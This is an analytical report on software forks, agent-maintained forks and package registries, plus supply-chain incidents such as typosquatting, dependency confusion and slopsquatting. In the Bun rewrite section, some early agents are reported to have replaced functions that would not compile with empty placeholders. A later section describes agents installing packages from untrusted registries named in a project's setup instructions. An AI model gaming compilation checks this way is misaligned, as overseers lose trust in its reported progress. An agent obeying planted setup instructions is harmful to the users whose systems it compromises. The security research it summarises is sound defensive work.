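Wikipedia also overrepresents forks that succeeded, because an attempt that was abandoned after a few months would probably not be mentioned there. According to the study's figures, all 44 forks that developers started because the original was ending were still active.

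However, the study's definition of a fork leaves out some smooth replacements. The developers of Ethereal, a tool for analysing network traffic, renamed it Wireshark because of a trademark problem. The study did not count this as a fork because the same community continued the work. Users may follow most readily when all the maintainers move together, so the definition may exclude the conditions that most favour replacement.

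Zhou and colleagues ran an automated classifier on GitHub's 47 million forks rather than studying only well-known ones. It identified 15,306 hard forks, of which 14,254 had copied a project that was active at the time. The fork outlasted the original in 51% of these cases and did not in 44%. In the other 5%, both remained active.

These figures make forks look much more successful than the Wikipedia sample does, but Zhou and colleagues also judged survival by commits, not users. If a small project ends because its only developer loses interest, a fork that continues for a few more months counts as the survivor, even if nobody switched to it. The classifier also kept only forks with at least three stars and some further sign of independence, such as a year of development, contributions from outsiders or a new name, so it mostly excluded forks that tried to attract users and failed.

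The other 1,052 hard forks copied an inactive project, and 60% of them stayed active for more than two quarters. This is probably a more realistic success rate for revivals than the 100% in the Wikipedia sample, although it still omits attempts that attracted no interest. In 56 cases the original became active again too, so a revival doesn't always leave users with only one active project.

### How many users forks gained

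Package registries offer better evidence of use because they record each package's dependencies. *Reuse and maintenance practices among divergent forks in three software ecosystems* (Businge, Openja and colleagues, 2022) compared 10,357 forks published on npm with their originals. On average, 80 other packages depended on the original and 1.7 on the fork, with medians of two and zero.

The forks therefore had about 2% of the pairs' combined dependents, less than the 5% share assumed in the earlier examples. With a 2% share, if agents respond strongly to popularity (k = 2), the bias a fork needs to gain ground rises from 19 to nearly 50. The forks' share of new choices may have been higher than 2%, because the totals include packages that adopted the original before the fork existed. Many forks also served a narrower purpose and may never have competed for the original's users.

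A few forks had far more dependents than their originals. An earlier analysis by Businge, Decan and colleagues, *An Empirical Investigation of Forks as Variants in npm*, found 2,046 packages that depended on the fork selenium-server and only 97 that depended on the original, selenium, which its developers appear to have abandoned. In another pair, the fork had 1,043 dependents and the original had none. But the fork was called "replace" and the original "replace2", so the fork's users may have come with an established name instead of switching from the original.

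The earlier analysis covered 12,813 forks. The later one dropped 2,456 (19%) of them because the fork or its original was no longer on GitHub, even though the packages were still on npm. This could bias the average in either direction, because many of the deleted forks had probably failed and some of the deleted originals may have been replaced by their forks. Both analyses also exclude forks whose developers gave up before publishing a package, which probably makes forks look more successful than they were.

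### What moved users in well-known cases

Famous cases show how users came to switch to a fork, though not how often forks win. XFree86 once provided the graphical display on most Linux systems. In 2004 it adopted a licence incompatible with the GPL, which covers much other free software. Zhou and colleagues recount that most developers and users quickly adopted a fork, X.Org, and that XFree86's core team soon disbanded. Linux distributions, which package programs for their users, also switched, so many people moved to the fork just by upgrading their system.

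LibreOffice also gained users this way. It forked from OpenOffice.org in 2010, after Oracle bought Sun, the project's sponsor. Robles and González-Barahona attribute the fork to the community's concerns about Oracle's commercial strategy. Many leading contributors left together, and the Linux distribution Ubuntu made LibreOffice its default office suite in April 2011. Windows users had no distributor to switch them, and many kept downloading OpenOffice because they knew the name. In 2020, when OpenOffice had gone six years without a major release, LibreOffice's developers publicly asked the OpenOffice project to tell its users about LibreOffice.

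Valkey, a fork of the data store Redis, had the support of both contributors and distributors. In March 2024, the company behind Redis replaced Redis's open-source licence with more restrictive ones. Several long-standing contributors started Valkey within days, with backing from Amazon and Google. Fedora, another Linux distribution, replaced Redis with Valkey in its October 2024 release. Most programs could switch easily because Valkey was compatible with Redis. Redis restored an open-source option in May 2025, which removed the original reason for the fork, but Valkey continued as a separate project.

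OpenTofu, a fork of the cloud infrastructure tool Terraform, had a harder start because it needed a largely new team. It began after HashiCorp, which employed most of Terraform's core developers, restricted Terraform's licence in August 2023. HashiCorp also limited its public registry of Terraform add-ons to use with Terraform, and OpenTofu opened its own, which is a precedent for a fork that brings a new registry with it. Terraform kept its developers and its name, and continued under the new licence.

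Sometimes the original project adopts the fork's code and keeps its own name. Contributors to Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, started io.js in late 2014 because of a dispute over how its sponsor managed the project. The two sides settled the dispute and merged io.js back into Node.js in 2015. Robles and González-Barahona describe a similar outcome for EGCS, a fork of the compiler GCC. The GNU project judged EGCS technically superior and made it the official GCC. Users of Node.js and GCC received the forks' work without having to switch projects. Mergers were rare in the Wikipedia sample, but they can affect more of the software people run than many forks that survive independently.

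The original project can also win its users back. Linux once had its own fork of GNU libc, a library that almost every program needs. Linux returned to the original after GNU libc's maintainers improved it. The maintainers could not adopt some of the fork's changes because its records didn't make clear who had written them. Projects with strict rules on authorship might have similar trouble accepting fixes from an agent-maintained fork.

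Compatibility made switching easier in several of these cases, but someone usually had to make the switch on behalf of many users. Distributions changed a default, while the Node.js and GCC projects adopted the fork under the old name. Most packages on npm or PyPI have no such intermediary, so each dependent project must edit its own manifest. A coding agent that chooses packages for thousands of projects could have an effect similar to a distribution changing its default.

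### The cost of keeping up with upstream

A fork of an active project starts to fall behind as soon as upstream changes. Its maintainers must keep copying upstream's fixes, and each change of their own can make the next fix harder to copy. Most forks' maintainers do little of this. Among the npm pairs, Businge and colleagues found that 11% of forks had merged later upstream changes with Git's standard commands and 0.9% had copied individual changes. Upstream maintainers had merged ordinary pull requests from 7% of forks. These figures don't count fixes that developers rewrote or copied by hand.

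*Variant Forks* (Businge, Zerouali and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 105 maintainers of active forks and found several reasons for this lack of exchange between forks and their originals. Some projects had developed in different directions, some upstream maintainers ignored proposed changes, and some licence changes prevented sharing. Of the respondents, 72% said that no developer from the original project had helped maintain the fork in its first six months. Fork maintainers cared most about upstream's bug and security fixes. The survey covered only forks that were active alongside their originals, so it missed forks that had failed because they couldn't keep up.

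Copying a fix between forks can be difficult even when both sides want it. Ogenrwot and Businge (2025), in *Refactoring-Aware Patch Integration Across Structurally Divergent Java Forks*, studied 478 bug fixes from 14 pairs of related Java projects, where one project had the fix and the other lacked at least part of it. Git's cherry-pick command, which copies a single change, failed to transfer 64.4% of the fixes, usually because the receiving project had renamed or reorganised the code involved. One fix for the data-streaming system Kafka produced 12 conflicts across five files in LinkedIn's fork.

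Ogenrwot and Businge then tried a tool that temporarily reverses such renaming and reorganisation, applies the fix, and restores the project's structure. It succeeded with 52.8% of the fixes that had failed, which would raise the overall success rate from about 36% to about 70%. The sample contains only fixes that the receiving project had missed, so an average fix may be easier to transfer. But a fix that applies without conflicts could still be wrong for the receiving project.

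Technical difficulty is only one reason forks' changes don't reach the original project. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,820 active forks of popular GitHub projects. The median fork had offered only 7.19% of its commits to the original project, even though original projects merged 90% of the pull requests they received from forks. Technical concerns contributed to 17.3% of 5,000 rejected pull requests. More often, someone else had already made the change, the pull request broke the project's procedures, or the maintainers didn't want the change. An agent could avoid some duplicates and procedural errors, but better code wouldn't settle a disagreement about the project's direction.

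Zhu and colleagues also traced 33,767 commits from when they were created, through upstream's acceptance, to when the last fork pulled them in. The median time was 3.17 days, and waiting for forks to pull the changes accounted for 72.9% of the delay. These times include only changes that eventually arrived. Ogenrwot and Businge cite earlier research in which many missed fixes were a median of 52 weeks behind. A fork can therefore receive most updates promptly and still lack a few important ones for a year or more.

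Some of the missing changes affect security. Zhu and colleagues manually reviewed 153 cases in which a security-related change in one project seemed useful to a related one. In 83 of them, they confirmed the related project lacked the fix and was potentially vulnerable. The cases came from a search for missed fixes, so they can't be used to estimate what share of forks is vulnerable.

Agents may considerably reduce the work of keeping a fork up to date with the original project, because many of the tasks are repetitive and tests can check some of the results. But the original's maintainers can use agents too, and if they then release changes faster, forks will have more to copy. Easier maintenance could also lead developers to start many more forks, each with a smaller share of users. Forks of abandoned projects have no new changes to copy, which helps explain why revivals did well in the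 older studies.

### The cost of persuading users to switch

Many users stay with the original project even after its maintainers stop working on it. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024) summarises a study which found that the abandonment of widely used npm packages had directly exposed hundreds of thousands of projects, most of which never removed or replaced the abandoned package. Projects were more likely to remove or replace it if its maintainers had publicly announced that they were stopping, or if the project managed its dependencies carefully.

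Developers' own accounts give a different impression. In a survey of npm developers, *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026), 51 respondents (68%) said they had stopped using a dependency because of security concerns. Of these, 41 gave abandonment or deprecation as a reason. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a developer who has replaced one abandoned package may still depend on several others. The survey doesn't establish whether respondents switched to a fork, chose a different package or wrote their own code.

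Users can also remain on an abandoned fork. The Rust package tokio-tar, which reads and writes archive files, had more dependents than any other package in the async-tar family of forks. Its maintainers stopped work without making this clear to users, and many kept depending on it. In 2025, researchers disclosed a vulnerability that could let attackers run code through a malicious archive. Tokio-tar would not receive a fix, so its users had to move to another fork, astral-tokio-tar. An agent-maintained fork that replaced its original could leave users in the same position if its operator stopped paying for the agents.

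A temporary fork can become permanent once other software relies on it. One maintainer in the *Variant Forks* survey had forked a project because a change to an outside service had broken it. Upstream later fixed the problem, but by then the maintainer's other projects depended on the fork. This is a small example of the fifth link, in which leaving becomes hard. Agents might make it easy to move back, but someone would still have to decide it was worth doing.

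An agent's ability to edit a manifest does little to make switching to a fork easier if a person still chooses the packages. If the agent chooses, a person's habits and reluctance to do the work no longer hinder the switch, but the model's tendency to pick established names still does.

Agents could make the biggest difference for abandoned packages that nobody monitors. An agent asked to update a project could check every dependency, including transitive ones, for an archived repository or a notice from its maintainers. A maintained fork would gain a user only if the agent then chose it over a competing package or code it would write itself.

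## The first agent-maintained forks and registries

Many past forks fell behind because their maintainers lacked the time to copy changes from upstream. A few companies now give that job to coding agents, and others have had agents rewrite a whole project. In the best-documented cases, which date from 2026, agents do much of the work, but people still decide which project to use.

### How Cohere updates its fork

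vLLM is an open-source program that runs language models and serves their answers. The AI company Cohere uses it to develop its own models and to serve customers, and keeps a fork with support for more models, faster code for some operations and extra tests. Upstream publishes a release every few weeks, often with changes to hundreds of files, and Cohere then has to fit its own changes onto the new version.

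Cohere's *Automating fork maintenance with AI agents* (2026) describes how a coding agent does this:

1. The agent works out which upstream release the fork is based on, looks for a newer one, and asks a person to confirm the update.
2. The person names the tests that must pass. The agent runs them on the existing fork first, so that it has a working version to compare with.
3. The agent backs up the fork and replays Cohere's changes on top of the new release. If the two conflict, it examines what upstream changed between releases and resolves the conflict.
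4. It runs the tests again, repairs whatever fails, and repeats this until everything passes or it has to ask a person for help.
5. It summarises the changes and test results, and offers to publish the updated fork.

The instructions are in five skill files, which Cohere has published. The company had already automated part of the job with a script that attempted each update and reused recorded solutions to earlier conflicts. A developer handled the rest, often with a model's help. The agent took over the developer's role of deciding what to fix and when to test again.

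In the worked example, the fork contained one change by Cohere, which turned on a test of its speech-recognition model. The test measures word error rate, roughly the percentage of words the model gets wrong, and passes at 11.92 or below. After the update to vLLM 0.19.1, the rate was 100. The agent compared the two upstream releases and traced the failure to a newer version of transformers, a library vLLM depends on. The new version handled the start of the model's prompt differently. The agent added a workaround, and the rate returned to about 11.92 within one session. The bug affected everyone who ran this model on vLLM, so Cohere also submitted a proper fix upstream.

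This is good evidence that an agent can diagnose an unexpected fault, but weak evidence that it can maintain a heavily modified fork. Cohere's change uncommented one line, so upstream changes had almost nothing to conflict with. Conflicts were the main obstacle when Ogenrwot and Businge tried to copy fixes between older forks.

Cohere reports that absorbing a release used to take weeks of intermittent attention and now takes days. It gives no figures for individual releases, and elsewhere in the post it describes days as the goal. Agents also needed people's help with a second fork, of transformers itself, when a major release removed old options and changed some defaults. They fixed several of the resulting problems alone.

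Cohere maintains the vLLM fork for its own systems, so the fork doesn't compete for upstream's users. The fix Cohere submitted would, if anything, make upstream more attractive by removing one reason to keep a private patch. The published skill files could have a wider effect, because they make it easier for anyone with a good set of tests to maintain a fork.

### Faster upstream changes and private forks

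Upstream projects can use agents too. About a month before Cohere's post, Frank Denis, the creator of the cryptography library libsodium, argued in *AI slop is hard to fork* (2026) that AI-written changes make forks harder to maintain. Large reorganisations were once rare because they took a maintainer a lot of time. Now one prompt can rename functions and move code across many files. This takes the upstream maintainer little effort, but everyone with a fork has to fix what the changes break.

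Denis expects the quality of a fork to decline with each repair. When developers first write a change, they know why each line is there and test it against the code around it. After several painful updates, they just want the program to compile and the tests to pass, so new bugs and vulnerabilities get in. Denis sees three options: stop following upstream, keep repairing the fork, or ask an AI to write a competing version from scratch.

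Cohere's example partly answers this objection, since the agent handled a release that Cohere describes as substantial. But an agent that works until the tests pass has the same narrow aim as Denis's tired developer, and Cohere acknowledges that a fork with few tests gives the agent a weak signal. Neither source measures how a fork's quality changes over many updates. A much better trial than one release would be to have an agent update a fork with large local changes for a year, and then search for bugs that the fork's tests missed.

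The Stack Report's *Deploy your fork* (2026), a newsletter by an open-source maintainer, is more optimistic about upkeep. It argues that writing and updating code now take little effort, while reviewing a stranger's code still takes an evening. It therefore recommends that developers stop sending changes upstream by default and install their own forks instead. The suggested methods range from installing directly from a Git branch to running a private package server for a team.

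If many developers followed this advice, upstream packages would lose installs and some useful fixes. But, as with other private copies, the installs would be spread too thinly for any supplier to become dominant. Denis's third option would have a similar result.

### Bun's fork of the Zig compiler

Some improvements stay in a fork because the upstream project doesn't accept code written the way they were. The JavaScript tool Bun was written mostly in the programming language Zig until May 2026. Its developers kept a fork of Zig's compiler, which turns source code into a form computers can run. In spring 2026 they changed the fork so that Bun compiled four times as fast. Willison (2026) quotes them as saying they had no plans to offer the change to Zig, which bans contributions written by language models.

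The ban covers bug reports, code and comments, including translations. Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation defends it by explaining that Zig's team helps newcomers through imperfect first contributions because some of them will become trusted, long-term contributors. Reviewing a model's code takes time without helping anyone become such a contributor, even if the code is perfect.

If many upstream projects adopted similar bans, agent-written improvements might accumulate only in forks, which could eventually become better than the originals. The Zig case doesn't establish this, because Zig would probably have rejected the change even without its ban. In *Bun's Zig fork got 4x faster compilation times*, a Zig contributor calls AI "entirely besides the point" and raises two technical objections.

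The first concerns the part of the compiler that works out what each piece of code means. Bun's fork does this work in parallel. Zig's developers plan to do the same, but results could depend on the order in which the compiler handles the pieces, so they have been changing the language to remove that dependence. Bun's fork lacks those changes. The contributor predicts from the compiler's design that the same program might therefore compile on one attempt and fail on the next, but the post includes no test of the fork.

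The other objection is about priorities. Bun's developers also split up the work of LLVM, a separate tool that Zig can use to generate machine code, but LLVM's speed limits how much this can help. Zig's team has instead written a replacement for LLVM. In the contributor's example, it cut a full build of the Zig compiler from about two minutes to 31 seconds. Rebuilding after a small edit took less than 0.4 seconds. The replacement wasn't yet stable on ARM processors, so some developers would still have had reason to want Bun's version.

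Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*, reported on 14 May that Bun had merged a version written in Rust and that 1.3.14 was its last release in Zig. The fork thus lost its most prominent user within weeks of the speed-up. Bun's users had been running code compiled by the fork, but they had not chosen it, and Bun's developers could abandon it without asking them to switch anything.

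### When agents rewrite the original

Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he switched to Rust because he was tired of fixing crashes and leaks one at a time, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that cause them. He works at Anthropic and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with as many as 64 copies of Claude working at once. One agent wrote each change, and at least two others looked for faults in it, seeing only the change, not the writer's reasoning. Some early agents replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders, so Sumner rewrote the instructions to stop this.

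The rewrite added more than a million lines, too many for a person to review in that time. Sumner instead monitored the workflows, read some of their output and relied on Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks. Those tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against the Rust version. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in the two days after the first full test run.

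Willison found that by July Anthropic was shipping the Rust version of Bun inside Claude Code, so it was running on millions of devices, although it had not yet had a regular Bun release. An ordinary update gave Claude Code users a program largely rewritten by agents. The update involved no fork, and users did not have to make a decision about packages.

An original project can thus come to rely on agents while keeping its name, its users and its place in the training data. A preference for popular packages protects the original from new forks, but it would also keep sending users to a project that agents had taken over. Bun's rewrite doesn't by itself make the project agent-maintained, since that depends on who makes the routine changes afterwards. Even so, it seems easier for agents to take over an existing project than to replace it with a fork, because no one has to edit a manifest.

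Developers unhappy with such a change can start a fork, though they may use agents too. One experimental fork of Bun, which does not yet threaten Bun's position, currently accepts only contributions made with a language model's help. Its developers plan to lift this rule once the code is cleaner and the tests pass, and they warn that the fork has numerous known, unpatched vulnerabilities.

### Cloudflare's reimplementation of Next.js

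Vercel develops Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, and sells hosting for those sites. Cloudflare sells competing hosting and has long found Next.js sites difficult to run on its service. In February 2026, Cloudflare released vinext, which provides the same functions and accepts the same project files as Next.js but uses a different build tool, Vite.

Vinext is a reimplementation of Next.js rather than a fork, although critics have called it a "slop fork". In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes how one engineering manager directed Claude through more than 800 sessions. Claude wrote almost every line, using about $1,100 in tokens. That figure excludes Faulkner's time and years of work by others, since vinext uses Vite's code and takes many of its tests directly from Next.js. Claude also sometimes examined the internals of Next.js to find a bug,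 so vinext is not an independent implementation.

Agents reviewed each proposed change, and other agents responded to the reviews. Faulkner chose the architecture and regularly had to correct the model, which sometimes wrote plausible code that behaved differently from Next.js. At launch, the project had more than 1,700 small tests and 380 browser tests. Faulkner said the project covered 94% of Next.js 16's programming interface.

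Cloudflare measured build speed on one application with 33 routes, or page addresses.

| Version | Production build | Code sent to the browser, compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Next.js 16.1.6 | 7.38 seconds | 168.9 KB |
| vinext with Vite 7 | 4.64 seconds | 74.0 KB |
| vinext with Vite 8 | 1.67 seconds | 72.9 KB |

Faulkner describes these results as directional. They don't measure how fast the finished site responds to visitors, and one application can't represent all the sites that use Next.js.

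Faulkner credits the project's speed partly to Next.js itself, which has thorough documentation, thousands of tests, and years of public examples from which Claude had learned how it works. Careful maintenance can therefore make a project easier to copy. A small, poorly documented package would be harder to reproduce, even if its users needed a replacement more.

daily.dev's *Best of Vercel* (2026) reports that Vercel's leadership publicly criticised vinext and pointed out security vulnerabilities in it. Vercel had a commercial reason to publicise the vulnerabilities, but that doesn't make them less real. Moore's *Are AI Slop Forks Killing Software?* (2026) argues that the 6% of the interface vinext lacks is where years of security work and unusual cases accumulate. The 94% it covers could also contain faults, since a function can return the right page in every test and still be open to attack.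 Moore's employer, Builder.io, sells an AI development tool that it presents as an answer to such problems.

*Cloudflare's vinext project reaches beta 1* reports on the first beta, about 20 weeks after the project was announced. Sites still tended to build faster with vinext than with Next.js, but Next.js was faster from a cold start, when a server has to load the site before answering. Next.js could also prepare static pages during the build, whereas vinext stored them only after the first visit. According to the project's status note, reproduced by Best of JS, vinext has compatibility gaps and cannot yet replace Next.js in every application, although Faulkner called it a "drop-in replacement" at launch.

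Next.js has since gained a stable interface for running sites on other companies' hosting, so some users who might have switched to vinext can get what they wanted without leaving Next.js. Competition from vinext also gives Vercel a reason to keep that interface open.

Of these cases, vinext is the closest to the feared outcome, because Cloudflare supplies a skill file with instructions for moving a project from Next.js to vinext, which works with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other agents. The developer installs the file and asks for the migration, so a person still chooses the framework. Agents would be doing the routing if they suggested vinext unprompted in projects that would otherwise use Next.js, but there appears to be no published test of whether they do.

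Leaving could be easy at first, since a project's files stay mostly the same and Faulkner says about 95% of vinext is independent of Cloudflare. A trial version ran on Vercel's hosting after less than 30 minutes' work. Leaving becomes harder if a site adopts features tied to Cloudflare, such as an experimental one that uses Cloudflare's records of the site's traffic to decide which pages to prepare in advance.

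### The disputed just-bash fork

A smaller dispute between the same companies shows what a copy can lose. Vercel's just-bash imitates Bash, a common command-line program, so agents can run commands without direct access to the computer. In March 2026 Sunil Pai, a developer at Cloudflare, published a fork of it as @cloudflare/shell. Just-bash's Apache 2.0 licence allows this.

According to *Cloudflare Forks Vercel's 'Just Bash,' Igniting Renewed Open-Source Etiquette Debate*, Malte Ubl, Vercel's chief technology officer, complained that the fork had dropped the warning that the software was in beta and deleted several layers of defence. He also objected that it included a way of running Python that could give a program full access to the surrounding JavaScript system. Moore adds that the deleted defences included protection against prototype pollution, an attack that alters the basic objects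 from which JavaScript builds others.

The accounts disagree about the Python code. Moore writes that the fork kept a method that upstream had abandoned as impossible to secure, while the other account says the fork replaced a secure method with an insecure one. If Moore is right, the fault may have come from copying an old version, and following upstream's later changes could have prevented it.

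Pai called the fork a personal experiment and said some of the defences were redundant or incompatible on Cloudflare's system, which isolates programs differently. That could justify removing them for use on Cloudflare alone, but the fork was also advertised as working on other platforms, where the defences mattered more. According to AbhikrX in *G'day everyone*, Pai admitted that leaving out the experimental label was a mistake. Ubl later apologised for making the dispute public.

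The companies' pages confirm only part of this. Upstream's description, in *just-bash*, carries a beta warning and directs readers to a security model. In its March release note, reproduced by NewReleases, Cloudflare says that a new @cloudflare/shell replaces "the previous bash interpreter", and it now describes the package as something other than a Bash interpreter. Neither company's page lists the code that the fork removed, so the specific security claims rest on Ubl's account and on reports of it. None of these sources shows that an agent made the changes, despite the label "slop fork".

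The fork lasted too briefly to compete with the original. Socket's *just-bash* page showed about 704,000 weekly downloads of the original package in July, months after Cloudflare had replaced its fork. Cloudflare now publishes different software under the name @cloudflare/shell, so anyone studying that package's downloads would need to separate the fork's users from its successor's.

### Companies that sell patched packages

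Some companies sell repaired copies of open-source software through their own registries. Chainguard rebuilds Java, Python and JavaScript packages from their source code. Root and Echo are better known for repairing container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. All three say they use AI agents in their process. An agent typically studies a newly reported vulnerability, finds the original project's fix, adapts it to the older version a customer uses, and tests the result.

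The companies also say engineers supervise this work, but these descriptions are marketing and give little indication of how many patches a person reads. They also don't show that these suppliers are agent-maintained, because a build system can rebuild thousands of packages with ordinary scripts and use an agent only when something breaks.

The main customers are businesses that have to show auditors or clients that their software has few known vulnerabilities. Such a business can adopt a supplier by changing the registry address in its package managers. Its developers and agents then request packages by their usual names and receive the supplier's copies. An agent's tendency to choose well-known packages doesn't protect upstream projects from being replaced this way, because an agent that requests python-dateutil can still receive the supplier's version.

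This makes patched registries a more plausible route to agent-maintained suppliers than forks with new names. But the customer's security team chooses the registry, so the first link fails. More use by one business also doesn't obviously make agents elsewhere more likely to choose the same supplier. A customer can easily restore the old address, but if it has relied on repaired copies of old versions, it would then have to upgrade many packages at once or accept their vulnerabilities again. This could keep it with the supplier for years.

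### AI companies and the tools that install packages

The owner of an install tool can also redirect many installs without changing what agents prefer. Anthropic already owns Bun, which includes a package manager that can replace npm's. Sumner reports more than 22 million monthly downloads of Bun's command-line program, but this figure doesn't measure how many people use Bun to install packages.

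OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Astral, which makes uv, a widely used tool for installing Python packages. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Acquire Startup Astral, Expanding Push Into Coding* (2026) reported that Astral's team would join the group that makes Codex. OpenAI promised to keep supporting Astral's open-source tools while looking for ways to connect them more closely with Codex. It said the purchase needed regulatory approval and the companies would remain separate until then. It is unclear whether the deal has since closed.

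The owner of such a tool could favour a supplier by changing the default registry or recommending certain packages during installation. In 2025 Astral also announced pyx, a hosted Python registry for companies. A company with its own agent, installer and registry could influence every stage from choosing a package to delivering its code.

Permissive licences limit this power. An Astral developer quoted by Willison says they reduce the worst outcome to "fork and move on", since anyone may continue uv without OpenAI. People would still have to maintain the fork and persuade users to switch, which the history of older forks suggests is difficult while the original remains healthy. A Python forum discussion, *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, raises a related concern about python-build-standalone, a set of ready-to-run copies of Python that many packaging tools use. One participant hopes the Python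 project will take over their distribution so that no single company owns it.

OpenAI has continued to buy development tools. On 4 November, it announced an agreement to acquire Pierre, which stores code and makes software for reading and reviewing changes. The acquisition would give OpenAI more influence over where agents keep their work, though Pierre doesn't make a package installer.

The companies that made these purchases could redirect installs, but the purchases are not evidence that anyone has done so. Bun still gets packages from npm by default, and uv gets them from PyPI. Claude Code often chooses Bun, which moves users toward a tool that Anthropic owns, but a developer who installs React with Bun still receives the package published by React's maintainers. Evidence of rerouting would require a change in what these tools deliver, such as a new default registry or a fork that replaces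 an upstream package, followed by a measurable shift in installs.

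## Incidents in which a name sent installs to the wrong package

Security incidents provide some of the few measurements of installs moving from one supplier to another. In each, a developer or an agent wanted one package and got another because of a mistaken name, a package manager's default or a line in an instruction file. Some were researchers' demonstrations and others were attacks. Most of the substitutes were empty or malicious, so users had no reason to keep them once they noticed. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how many installs a name can redirect than of whether users would keep a useful substitute.

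### Misspelt names

Typosquatting means registering a name that resembles a popular package's and waiting for people to request it by mistake. For a bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg, Nikolai Tschacher measured how often this happens. According to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*, he published packages under 214 names on PyPI, npm and RubyGems. Between November 2015 and January 2016, the packages ran 45,334 times on 17,289 computers. They were harmless. Each warned the user that it was probably the wrong package and sent Tschacher a report.

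Edge (2016) reports in *Typosquatting in package repositories* that installs came from 15,221 internet addresses for PyPI, 1,631 for RubyGems and 525 for npm. About 43% of the installs had administrative rights, which would have given a malicious package control of the whole computer. The average computer ran the code 2.6 times, and about a tenth of the addresses that Tschacher could trace belonged to Amazon's cloud service, so some of the mistakes were probably in scripts that repeated them automatically.

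People also guessed package names. Tschacher's program collected records of earlier failed installs, which included shortened names, such as "scikit" for scikit-learn, and the names of tools that weren't on the registry. Some of these names were effective at attracting installs in the second phase of the experiment.

In 2017, a malicious npm package called crossenv, which imitated cross-env, reached more than 700 computers, according to *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025). PyPI avoids this confusion by treating hyphens, underscores and dots in names as equivalent, but npm doesn't.

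Registries have had more difficulty blocking similar names in general. When PyPI's developers discussed a rule against them, an analysis found that 18 of 40 past typosquats were within two single-character edits of their targets. A rule based on that distance would have missed the other 22 and blocked legitimate packages with similar names.

Coding agents make fewer simple spelling mistakes. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested nine combinations of model and agent software on projects whose setup instructions contained a fault, such as a wrong package name or an untrusted source. The agents caught obvious misspellings in nearly every run but caught plausible variants of a real name less reliably. Most installed packages from an unfamiliar registry when the instructions listed one. The same model sometimes caught a problem when running in one company's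 agent software but missed it in another's.

An agent may therefore notice an unfamiliar fork name more readily than an unfamiliar registry. Many companies legitimately list their own registries in a project's files, so accepting one isn't always careless. But doing so lets whoever writes those files change where packages come from with little resistance from the agent.

### One name on two registries

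Dependency confusion can redirect an install even when the name is correct. Companies often keep internal packages on a private registry and get everything else from a public one. If someone publishes a public package under a private package's name, the package manager finds two packages with that name and uses a rule to choose one.

In February 2021, security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed that many companies' tools had installed a public package instead of the internal one with the same name, usually because the public package had a higher version number and the tools treated it as an update. Packet Storm's *Obvious Supply Chain Attack Hits Dozens Of Companies* reports that Birsan collected names from the software of 35 companies and received $130,000 in rewards for reporting the flaw. Naked Security's *How one man silently infiltrated dozens of high-tech networks* (2021) lists Apple,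 Microsoft, Uber and Yelp among the companies whose published code mentioned internal packages. Birsan's substitute packages only reported that they had run, and he worked under the companies' own testing rules. Neither account gives the number of installs.

Preferring familiar names offers no protection here, just as it offers none with registries of patched packages. Birsan's disclosure led to advice that companies block their build systems from using public registries, list exact versions and check cryptographic hashes. Companies had to adopt these measures themselves, and the default settings that had led to the wrong package being installed mostly stayed the same.

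The same weakness affected PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, 22 months later. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions, needed a package called torchtriton. PyTorch supplied it from its own registry but had not registered the name on PyPI, and someone else registered it there. From 25 to 30 December 2022, people who installed the nightly build for Linux with pip, Python's standard package manager, received the PyPI package instead of PyTorch's.

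PyTorch (2022) attributed the mistake to PyPI taking precedence over PyTorch's own registry. *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023) describes pip's rule slightly differently: pip combines the files from every registry in its settings and picks the best match, regardless of source. Either way, PyTorch's users ran the same install command as before, so they had no reason to expect a change of supplier.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious PyTorch Package Downloaded Thousands of Times* reports more than 2,300 downloads of the malicious substitute package in the week before 1 January. The package collected files and system information and sent them to an outside server. The harmful program ran only when other code loaded the package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so it probably affected fewer computers than the download count suggests. Users of PyTorch's stable version were unaffected.

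PyTorch learned of the problem on 30 December. It renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder on PyPI so that nobody else could take the new name. This protected PyTorch's users but did not change how pip chose between registries.

Stufft's proposal, published in February 2023, would make pip stop with an error if two remote registries offered the same package name, unless the registries' records linked the two packages or the user had said which registry to use. It was still provisional in February 2026, pending working versions in pip, PyPI and at least one other registry.

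Astral's uv already has a stricter default, which checks registries in order and stops at the first one that has the package. A company that lists its private registry first will therefore not receive a stranger's package of the same name from PyPI. Astral cites torchtriton as an example of what this default is meant to prevent.

This also means that if a company puts a registry of patched packages at the top of the list, uv will take any package that registry carries from there, even when PyPI has a newer version. Stufft's proposal would let a registry declare that its locally patched copy is the same project as the one on PyPI. Both rules guard against accidental changes of supplier, but neither would stop a company from moving its installs to an agent-maintained registry on purpose.

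In Bagmar and Saraf's test, every combination that used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot caught dependency confusion, but those that used Codex or Cursor usually didn't.

### Names that models invent

Slopsquatting means registering package names that language models have made up. In *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Park credits the term to Seth Larson. A model may combine parts of real package names into one that sounds right, and an attacker can register that name and wait for a developer or agent to install the package.

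In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of how often models recommend packages that do not exist. They used 16 models, released in 2023 and 2024, to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Slashdot reports that 440,445 of the models' package recommendations, or 19.7%, were for packages that did not exist. The average was about 5% for commercial models and nearly 22% for open ones. When the researchers repeated the queries, 43% of the invented names appeared again, and an attacker can more easily predict names that recur.

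In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). Churilov later checked suspect names against the live registries and counted a name as invented only if no package had that name when the model wrote it.

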